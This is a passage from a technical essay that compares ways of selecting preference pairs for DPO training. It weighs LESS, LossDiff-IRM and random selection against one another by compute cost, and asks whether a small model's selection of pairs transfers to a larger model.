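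The second reason applies much less to fixed datasets. Other language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback and the OLMo 2 data, so a given pair may compare two responses that the model being trained would never write. Fixed datasets also come with labels, some of them wrong, and an influence score uses the label. An online selector chooses pairs before the judge labels them, so it can't find mislabelled pairs, which is the main use of influence methods. Entropy and absolute margin also don't depend on a target, so they may show that a pair would change the model, but not whether the change would be good.

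*Random Is Hard to Beat* is direct evidence against one uncertainty rule for choosing pairs in online training, for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues did not test methods that seek diverse pairs, and they leave open whether the result holds for larger models. For influence scores on fixed data, the study is mainly a reason to include random selection as a baseline.

### Re-tests of LESS in instruction tuning

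The closest evidence on target-based scores with repeated runs comes from instruction tuning, where the examples are single responses rather than preference pairs. In the original *LESS* experiments on Llama-2-7B, LESS beat a random 5 percent of the data by more than four standard errors on each of the three tasks.

Nayak and colleagues found in their re-test that random subsets caught up with many selection methods as the subsets grew, which limits how far this result extends.

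A simple calculation shows why size helps random selection. Suppose every example's gradient has a component of length 1 in the target's direction and unrelated components with a combined length of 20. A single example then points almost at right angles to the target. In an average over n random examples, the unrelated part shrinks to 20/√n, while the useful part stays at 1. With 1,000 examples, the average has a cosine of 0.85 with the target direction, and with 30,000 it has a cosine of 0.99. Selection can still make the useful component longer, but it can hardly improve the direction. (Training takes many steps and not one average step, so this is only a rough guide.)

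The calculation holds only if training on the pool moves the model toward the target on average. If the average effect is zero or negative, more random data won't help. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the aim was to undo something the model had learned from DPO on the full dataset, so a larger random sample would only have taught the same thing more reliably.

### When random selection should do well

Defenders of scoring can accept most of the negative results. They would reply that scores shouldn't be expected to help much when the pool is clean and the target is broad, because random selection already does well there. If 2 percent of the pairs are bad, even a perfect filter removes only two pairs per hundred. A broad target, such as general helpfulness, resembles the average of the pool, which a random sample already represents. On this view, scores should help when many pairs are bad or when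 the target differs from what a model would learn from most of the data.

The OLMo 2 results fit this reply well. So do those on UltraFeedback, if Zhang and colleagues are right that it contains a substantial amount of low-quality data. SAGE fits less well, since it beat random selection on mathematics pairs whose labels are probably quite reliable. But SAGE selects pairs the model has yet to learn, which can be useful even in a clean pool. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's result is harder to reconcile with the reply. They expected noisy labels in the summaries they used and still found no significant gain, though their test was too small to rule one out.

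If defenders of this reply called a pool clean only after a score had failed on it, they could explain away any failure. A better test would fix the noise in advance by flipping 0, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the labels in a training set, leaving the target set unchanged, and comparing scored and random subsets at each level over several draws and seeds. If the reply is right, the lead over random should grow with the share of flipped labels. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels only in the target set, which tests how well the selection tolerates a noisy target set rather than how much it gains from a noisy pool.

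## What scoring costs compared with training

Drawing pairs at random takes almost no computation, but scoring requires running a model on every candidate, including those the developer will discard. If the purpose of selection is to save computation, scoring must use less than it saves in training. In papers that report better results from 10 or 50 percent of the data, the computation reported often covers only the final training run.

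### Counting in epochs

We can measure the computation needed for scoring in epochs of ordinary training on the full dataset. Training on a pair takes a forward pass and a backward pass. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) makes the usual assumption that the backward pass needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so an epoch takes as much computation as three forward passes over the data. Computing a gradient for scoring takes the same two passes as training, so computing one for every pair takes about one epoch's worth of computation at one checkpoint, and k epochs' worth at k checkpoints.

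Suppose a developer scores the pairs with the usual *LESS* settings, keeps the highest-scoring half and trains on it for one epoch. Let one unit be the compute needed to train on all the pairs for one epoch. The warm-up, four epochs on 5 percent of the pairs, takes 0.2 units, computing gradients at four checkpoints takes 4, and the final run takes 0.5. The total is 4.7 units, compared with 1 for training on everything and 0.5 for training on a random half.

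Keeping fewer pairs barely reduces the total, because scoring makes up most of it. With 5 percent of the pairs kept, the total is still 4.25, where 1 is one epoch of training on all the pairs. Each additional epoch on half the data saves 0.5, so the final run would have to last more than 8.4 epochs to offset the 4.2 used for scoring.

The table shows what happens when other parts of the example change.

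| Method | Warm-up | Scoring | Final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random half | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradients at four checkpoints | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Gradients at one checkpoint | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Four checkpoints, scoring model a tenth the size | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Four checkpoints, cost shared by ten runs | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.92 per run |
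| One forward pass per pair | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.03 |

A smaller scoring model brings the total just below 1, provided that the pairs it chooses suit the larger model. Sharing the scoring compute across nine training runs also breaks even, but only if the developer would have trained nine models on this dataset anyway. A score that takes a single forward pass roughly breaks even in one run, and the warm-up accounts for more than a third of its overhead.

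### Adjusting the estimate

LoRA reduces the compute needed for each gradient. A backward pass carries the error signal down through the layers and computes the gradient of each weight, and these two steps take about equal compute. With LoRA, most weights are frozen and the second step nearly disappears, so a gradient takes about as much compute as two forward passes instead of three. If the final run updates all the weights, the example's total falls from 4.7 to 3.3. If the final run also uses LoRA, scoring and training both take less compute and the ratio stays the same.

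Per-pair gradients are also harder to compute in batches. Training needs only the summed gradient of a batch, which one backward pass provides, but scoring needs each pair's gradient separately. The simplest program handles one pair at a time, which leaves much of a modern GPU idle. The number of operations doesn't change, but scoring can take much longer and cost much more money.

DPO adds forward passes through the reference model. This model never changes, so one sweep, at a third of an epoch, can supply its log-probabilities for every checkpoint and for the final run. Training on everything then costs 1.33 and the gradient method 5.03, so the ratio falls from 4.7 to 3.8. (A cosine between plain DPO gradients doesn't need the reference model, because the pair's weight cancels.)

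Gradients take up little storage after random projection. For the 378,341 pairs in the OLMo 2 dataset, storing 8,192 half-precision numbers per pair takes 378,341 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 6.2 gigabytes per checkpoint. Unprojected LoRA gradients with a hundred million entries would need about 76 terabytes. A developer with only one target can avoid storing the pairs' gradients by computing the target gradient first, then taking its dot product with each pair's gradient immediately and discarding the pair's gradient.

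Stored gradients can be reused for several targets, and *LESS* reports that the final comparison takes less than a minute. LossDiff needs a new copy of the model and another forward pass over the data for every target. With the same short warm-up and small target sets, LossDiff takes less compute for up to about eleven targets. Beyond that, gradients from four checkpoints take less.

### What the researchers measured

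The reported costs differ in what they include, so the table also converts the times to seconds per candidate.

| Data and model | Method | Reported cost | Seconds per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 instruction examples, 7B | LESS | 54 A100-hours | 0.72 |
| 378,341 OLMo 2 pairs, 7B | LESS | 128 H100-hours, $320 | 1.2 |
| 378,341 OLMo 2 pairs, 7B | Probing vector | 12 H100-hours, $30 | 0.11 |
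| 378,341 OLMo 2 pairs | Toxicity ratings by a language model | $500 | – |
| 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 1B | Exact influence | 10 H100-hours | 7.2 |
| 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 1B | LossDiff-IRM | 5 minutes on an H100 | 0.06 |
| 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs, Llama-3.1-8B | LossDiff-IRM | 2 h 14 min on an H100 | 0.16 |

Scoring in the first row took less time than the cost model predicts. The warm-up took 6 of the 54 hours, and the gradients took the other 48, or 12 per checkpoint. If 0.2 epochs of warm-up took 6 hours, a full epoch would take 30, so the gradients at each checkpoint took only as long as 0.4 epochs of training. The training run may have had overheads that the gradient computation avoided. Using 0.4 in the worked example lowers the total from 4.7 epochs to 2.3, which is still more than twice the compute needed to train on everything.

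The OLMo 2 measurements fit the cost model better. The probing vector needs one forward sweep, and Xiao and Aranguri found that LESS cost 10.7 times as much. If LESS uses four checkpoints, the cost model predicts a ratio of 12.6 with full backward passes and 8.4 with LoRA. By the same reasoning, one epoch of DPO on this dataset would take very roughly 48 H100-hours, including the reference model, or $120 at the $2.50 per hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume. Scoring with LESS would then cost nearly as much as three retraining runs.

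They describe the probing vector as over ten times cheaper than the alternatives "once trained", which leaves out the large expense of finding 150 prompts that triggered the harmful behaviour. To find them, they wrote 8,000 candidates with a language model and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the extra instruction, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini rated all of these responses, up to 3.2 million in total, which would cost around $2,000 at the price per response of the toxicity ratings. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so the expense doesn't affect its comparison with the probing vector. But the toxicity ratings didn't need the prompts, so they could be the cheapest option for a developer who has no examples of the behaviour yet.

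### Ten hours against five minutes

Zhang and colleagues use the 1B comparison to argue that LossDiff-IRM is practical and exact influence is not. The gap is large, but their table makes exact influence look much faster than it was, because it labels seconds per pair as pairs per second. On the smaller Qwen model, for example, computing the target gradients for 3,000 pairs took 4,651 seconds, or 1.55 seconds per pair, but the table lists 1.55 pairs per second.

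Even so, computing gradients explains little of the gap. On the 1B model, one forward pass over the 5,000 pairs took about two and a half minutes. If a gradient takes as long as three forward passes, computing gradients for those pairs and the 3,000 target pairs should take about 12 minutes, not 10 hours. Processing pairs one at a time would be slower, but probably not 50 times slower. LESS took 1.2 seconds per pair on a model about seven times the size, including gradients at several checkpoints. The 10 hours are therefore partly due to how Zhang and colleagues implemented the calculation.

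The 5 minutes don't include training the two models that LossDiff-IRM compares. By the same arithmetic, one epoch on the 5,000 pairs and another on the 3,000 target pairs would add around 12 minutes, not counting the reference model.

The main LossDiff-IRM experiments are a more realistic case. The warm-up is one epoch on the training pairs, and the copy trains on a target set a quarter as large. LossDiff-IRM therefore takes 1 epoch of compute for the warm-up, 0.25 for the copy and 0.67 for two forward sweeps, or 1.92 in total. Gradient similarity at one checkpoint would take 1 for the same warm-up, 1 for the pairs' gradients and 0.25 for the target's, or 2.25 in total. LossDiff-IRM saves only a third of an epoch by this estimate. Its practical advantage is that forward passes are easy to batch and need no special code.

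Zhang and colleagues then train for two epochs on 64 percent of the pairs, which brings the total to the equivalent of 3.2 epochs on the full dataset. Standard training on all the pairs takes two, so LossDiff-IRM uses less data but about 60 percent more compute. The same omission affects their comparison with RS-DPO, which creates new pairs by sampling responses. RS-DPO took 4 hours 34 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, about twice as long as LossDiff-IRM. Adding an estimated 4.2 hours for the two training runs raises LossDiff-IRM's time to 6.4 hours, which makes it slower than RS-DPO.

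Qi and colleagues note that a developer can cache margins and try several cutoffs without recomputing them. This saves computation during tuning, but the developer has to recompute the margins for a new checkpoint because they will have changed.

### Scoring during training

One way around the problem is to score pairs during training, which already runs a forward pass on each pair and so computes its loss and margin. Dropping half of each batch before the backward pass then saves a third of the total computation. An epoch takes 0.67 times the compute of a full epoch, with no separate scoring stage.

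*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a method of this kind, SamS, which chooses pairs within each batch. SamS took 2.4 hours, compared with 2.3 for ordinary DPO, so its own overhead used up any time saved, although it reduced GPU memory by 18 percent. Selective DPO, which scores pairs beforehand, took 6.0 hours, and 5.1 of those went on training additional models before the main run. (The listed parts add up to slightly more than the total.)

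Online selection can take far longer than random selection even when scoring uses no gradients. Oh and colleagues measured one cycle of collecting pairs and updating the model on an H200 GPU. It took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long. They attribute the difference to extra forward passes for generating candidates and computing entropies and margins. Active selection is meant to save labels, not compute, so the slowdown alone doesn't show whether it is worthwhile. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 12 cents, which is small if people label the pairs. But in these experiments, active selection gave no consistent gain over random selection with the same number of labels.

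### When gradient selection pays for itself

Yin and Rush studied this trade-off directly for instruction tuning. Instead of limiting the number of examples, they limit the total compute:

cost of training on the selected examples + cost of scoring all candidates ≤ budget

A scoring method that uses more compute leaves less for training, so it has to outperform a method that uses less compute for scoring and trains on more data. "Compute-Constrained Data Selection" compares LESS with random selection, word-frequency matching, a small embedding model, and perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts an example. The comparison covers three benchmarks and over 600 trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

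LESS usually performed best for a given number of training examples, but for a given total compute, word-frequency matching and embeddings outperformed it when the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters. LESS and perplexity did better than those two methods only on the 70-billion-parameter model, with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, and only once the training set exceeded 5 percent of the data. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model should be about five times the size of the scoring model for perplexity to justify its compute, and ten times for gradients.

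These ratios come from extrapolating a fitted curve:

performance = start + (ceiling − start) × (1 − e^(−λ × total cost / cost of full training))

where λ measures how efficiently a method turns compute into performance. As printed, the total cost includes scoring, so the formula predicts an improvement from scoring alone, before any training. The runs on the 70-billion-parameter model support the general conclusion, but I would treat the ratios of five and ten as rough guides.

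Their compute estimate for LESS also favors LESS. They put it at 8.27 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1.8 epochs, compared with 1.53 × 10¹⁸ for one forward sweep. This estimate relies on the original timings, in which a checkpoint took as much compute as 0.4 epochs. Their own general formula counts three forward passes per gradient, which would give 4.2 epochs.

Reusing LESS's computation across target tasks helped, but the number of tasks needed depended heavily on the benchmark. When the same 7-billion-parameter model was used for scoring and training, LESS matched the best low-compute methods on MMLU once its compute was spread over 10 tasks, and beat them at 20. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at 5 tasks and beat them at 10. On IFEval, it needed only 2 tasks to match them and 5 to beat them.

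*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) optimizes both how much data to use and which examples to choose. It searches for the subset that gives the best validation accuracy after a fixed number of training steps. A short run stops before the loss reaches a minimum, which makes implicit differentiation unreliable, so the method avoids differentiating through the training run. The budget limits training on the chosen subset and does not include the compute used for the search.

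### Which purposes justify the cost

Saving compute is usually a poor reason to score preference pairs with gradients, because DPO runs tend to be short and training on fewer pairs saves little. The exceptions are when a much smaller model scores the pairs for a large one, or when many runs or targets will share the same dataset.

Raising quality is a better reason to score pairs, since a developer may be willing to use several epochs of compute to get a better model. Scoring should then be compared with other uses of the same compute. In the worked example, 4.7 epochs would be enough for nine runs on random halves. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as SAGE's roughly did, the best of nine would be about 1 point above average. A validation set would not always identify the best run, and some of that run's lead would be luck on the test, but picking the best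 of nine is still a stronger baseline than a single random run.

Filters that use less compute are another alternative. Scoring every pair with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline takes about as much compute as 0.06 epochs of training an 8-billion-parameter model. This is roughly a thirtieth of what LossDiff-IRM uses, and it recovered more than half of the gain. LossDiff-IRM can still be worth the additional compute, but a developer should try the reward model first.

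The case for scoring is strongest in auditing, because the alternative is reading the data. At 30 seconds per pair, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to read the OLMo 2 dataset, while $320 buys a ranking that puts many of the relevant pairs near the top. Auditing is also useful even if it doesn't shorten the training run. An audit could use less compute if it picked the most suspicious tenth of the pairs with a forward-pass score and computed gradients only for those. With four checkpoints and the usual warm-up, that would take about 0.9 epochs instead of 4.2, but the audit would miss any relevant pairs outside that tenth.

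## Whether a selection made with one model suits another

Scoring pairs with a small model can make gradient selection take less compute than training on everything, but this only works if the selected pairs also suit the large model. Zhang and colleagues think a pair that helps one model may harm another, so developers have to recompute the scores for each model. The opposing view is that training data affects small and large models in much the same way, so developers can use a small model to select pairs for a large one.

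Researchers can check whether a small model's selection suits a large model by correlating the two models' scores or counting the pairs that both select. The only conclusive test is to train the large model on the small model's selection and compare it with a model trained on random pairs.

The overlap between two datasets can be a misleading guide to how similar the models trained on them will be. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs either with LESS or at random. The two remaining datasets had about 99 percent of their pairs in common, yet the model trained after random removal gave harmful responses almost twice as often as the other. Conversely, two random samples of 5 percent share few pairs but should produce similar models, because both represent the same pool.

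### Which part of a score should transfer

The gradient score for DPO is β(1 − σ(m)) × (d · t). Models of different sizes have different parameters, so their difference vectors d can't be compared directly, but d · t is a single number for each pair in each model. These numbers will tend to agree across two models if the same pairs are similar in both. For example, if a pair's label is plainly wrong and the target t is reliable, d · t should be negative in most competent models.

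The weight β(1 − σ(m)) depends on what each model has already learned. Suppose a pair has the same d · t in a small and a large model, but its margin is 0 in the small model and 3 in the large one. The weight alone then makes the small model's score about ten times as high. Plain cosine scores leave out the weight, so they should transfer better than dot products. By the same reasoning, a search for wrong labels should transfer better than a search for pairs that a model still has to learn. Both predictions come from the formula alone, and I would want to see them tested.

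### Overlap across five models

Zhang and colleagues compared the pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected for their five models. The overlap coefficient was higher between Pythia models than between models from different families. They take this as evidence that the quality of preference data depends on the model.

The share of pairs that the larger selection keeps sets the chance level, which is 0.64 for every comparison between families. Within the Pythia family it is 0.64 for two comparisons and 0.56 for the third, so the sizes of the selections can't explain the higher overlap there. Another table in the same paper gives this share as 64 percent for all five models, which would make chance 0.64 throughout. With chance at 0.64, an overlap of 0.75 would be only about 30 percent of the way from chance to full agreement.

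A comparison between two selections made with the same model is missing. Repeating the warm-up with the pairs in a different order would change the margins and therefore the selection. If two such selections for Llama overlapped by 0.80, an overlap of 0.75 between Llama and Qwen would mostly reflect variation between runs. That variation could be large, since rankings by margin can change a lot even within one training run.

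The Pythia models also used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the two 8-billion-parameter models used LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁴, so Pythia and Llama differ in training method as well as family. Llama and Qwen shared a setup, yet their selections overlapped less than those of the Pythia models, which suggests that family matters. But the higher learning rate may also have made their margins noisier, which would lower the overlap between any two selections.

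Zhang and colleagues also cite as evidence that LossDiff-IRM usually beat filters that ignore the model being trained, and that filtering by GPT-4 scores could even make Qwen3-8B-Base worse. The second point rests mainly on Vicuna-Bench, where the win rate fell from 62.14 percent with all the data to 52.19 percent with the filter. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about 5 points. On the UltraFeedback prompts and AlpacaEval, training on the filtered data scored within 1 point of training on all of it.

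LossDiff-IRM's advantage over a fixed filter doesn't show that a pair's value depends on the model, because the method may just be better at finding pairs that are good for every model. Testing this would require training Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama, but Zhang and colleagues trained each model only on its own selection.

### Pairs that are too difficult for a small model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reason to expect poor transfer in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They found that overly difficult pairs made alignment worse across four language models and two datasets, and that how difficult a pair a model can handle depends on its capacity. Their method, Selective DPO, leaves out the pairs that are too difficult. They report that it improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO.

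If they are right, a small model may reject pairs that a larger one could learn from, possibly including some of the most useful ones for the larger model. A large model may also choose pairs that are too difficult for a small one.

However, Gao and colleagues also found that models learned the examples in a consistent order across training runs. If that order also holds across model sizes, a small model can still rank the pairs for a large one, and only the cutoff has to change. Suppose a small model can handle the easiest 60 percent of a dataset and a large one the easiest 80 percent, under the same ranking. The small model's selection then leaves out a quarter of the pairs the large model could use. The overlap coefficient would still be 1, because every pair in the smaller selection is also in the larger one.

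The developer could fix this by trying several cutoffs on the large model, but that takes extra training runs, and two or three could easily use more compute than scoring every pair with the large model in a single forward pass.

### Small models as proxies in pretraining

The most detailed evidence for the opposing view comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data selection methods produced the other four. For each model size, they measured the loss on six test sets and correlated it with the largest model's loss across the ten training datasets.

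The correlations were generally high. A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, ranked the datasets similarly. Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, agreed well with the largest on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

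Ranking ten very different datasets is easier than ranking individual preference pairs from one dataset. Also, with only ten datasets, a measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.98.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested scores for individual training examples, but on image classifiers. They used TRAK, a method related to influence functions, to predict how the largest model's loss would change across random subsets of the training data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with scores from the largest model and at least 0.19 with scores from smaller models, including one a thousand times smaller. The smaller models' scores were therefore almost as accurate as the largest model's, but even the largest model's scores were not very accurate. They acknowledge that better methods might show a different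 relation between model size and accuracy.

Their last experiment is the most relevant because it includes the training run. They scored pretraining data with models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, used each model's scores to select a subset, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on each subset. All of the resulting models beat one trained on the same amount of random data, both on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used a quarter of the compute of the model trained on its selection.

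This range is much shorter than the one for the earlier correlations. Losses still agreed well at 175 times less compute, while selection had already begun to suffer at four times less. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that selection can be noticeably worse even when models agree closely. A developer who checks only whether scores correlate may therefore be too optimistic about using a very small model.

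Learning rates are another possible source of error. Suppose that moving a distance s along the gradient of dataset A changes the target loss by −s + 2s², and that the change for dataset B is −0.8s + 0.5s². At s = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.080 and B by 0.075. At s = 0.25, A lowers it by 0.125 and B by 0.169. Selection with a small model that takes short steps would therefore favor A, even though a large model that takes longer steps would do better with B. The same reversal could affect preference pairs, since influence scores estimate the effect of a small step and DPO runs differ widely in how far they move a model. Repeating the small runs at two or three learning rates would show whether the ranking is stable.

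### Training on another model's choices

Selections have also transferred between models in instruction-tuning runs. *LESS* used a smaller model to select examples for a larger one and for a model from a different family, and both did better when trained on these examples than on random ones. Yin and Rush found that a 7-billion-parameter scoring model could be worth its compute when it chose data for a 70-billion-parameter model.

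These results may not carry over to DPO. A good response to imitate is probably useful to many models, but one model can have almost learned a preference pair that another gets badly wrong. Instruction datasets also cover many tasks, and even a rough score can separate question answering from poetry. Preference pairs within a dataset such as UltraFeedback are harder to tell apart by their relevance to a broad target.

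The reward-model filter that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline provides some evidence that a small model can choose useful DPO data for another model. Its reward model is built on Pythia-1.4B. Across the five models, DPO on the filter's pairs scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval than DPO on the same number of random pairs, compared with 9.5 points higher for LossDiff-IRM.

The filter beat random selection in all 30 comparisons, which covered every model, both DPO and SLiC, and three prompt sets (UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval and Vicuna-Bench). These are single runs, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a consistent result. After DPO, the gain on AlpacaEval was largest for Llama (7.8 points) and smallest for Pythia-1.4B (2.7 points), the model on which the reward model was built. So there is no sign that a scoring model has to come from the same family as the model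 being trained.

Much of a pair's value therefore seems to be common to many models. The other four points or so may be specific to each model, or LossDiff-IRM may be the better filter. A reward model is trained on its own preference data, so its success doesn't guarantee that gradients or margins from a small model would work as well.

Deng and colleagues' score uses an external reward model as well as a small model's DPO margins, so their results can't establish that the margins alone transfer.

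Guo and colleagues replaced the reward model behind their preference-variance score with smaller versions of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They report that selecting prompts by variance still beat selecting them by the gap in reward. A small reward model could plausibly be enough, because the variance doesn't depend on which responses the model prefers.

But this makes only the reward model smaller. The responses still come from the model the developer is about to train, so the experiment doesn't test whether a small language model can stand in for a large one. The comparison with reward gaps also doesn't show how much worse a selection gets with a smaller reward model, since a weaker reward model could harm both methods.

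### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would use a small and a large model from the same family, with the same pool of preference pairs, target set, score and share of pairs kept. Each model would select its own subset. Both models would then train on both subsets, and on several random subsets of the same size.

Suppose the large model reaches a win rate of 84 percent when trained on its own selection, 81 percent on the small model's and 75 percent on random pairs. The small model's selection then gives 6 of the 9 points gained over random pairs, or two thirds. Whether that is good enough depends on how much compute the developer saves by using the small model to select.

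Finding out why the 3 points disappeared requires training the small model on each selection. If it also does 3 points better with the large model's selection, the large model selects better data. If it does 3 points better with its own selection, each model benefits from pairs chosen for it, as Zhang and colleagues would predict.

The experiment would need about 15 runs on each selection to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point loss in the large model. This assumes a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, the median that Oh and colleagues found for random selection. A benchmark with less variation would need fewer runs.

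I would also add a small scoring model from another family, to separate the effect of size from that of family. I would have the large model select again after a new warm-up, to show how much two selections differ when the model stays the same. I would run the whole comparison on two datasets, one with deliberately flipped labels and one with reliable labels but a wide range of difficulty. This would test whether small models are better at finding errors for a large model than at judging what the large model can learn.
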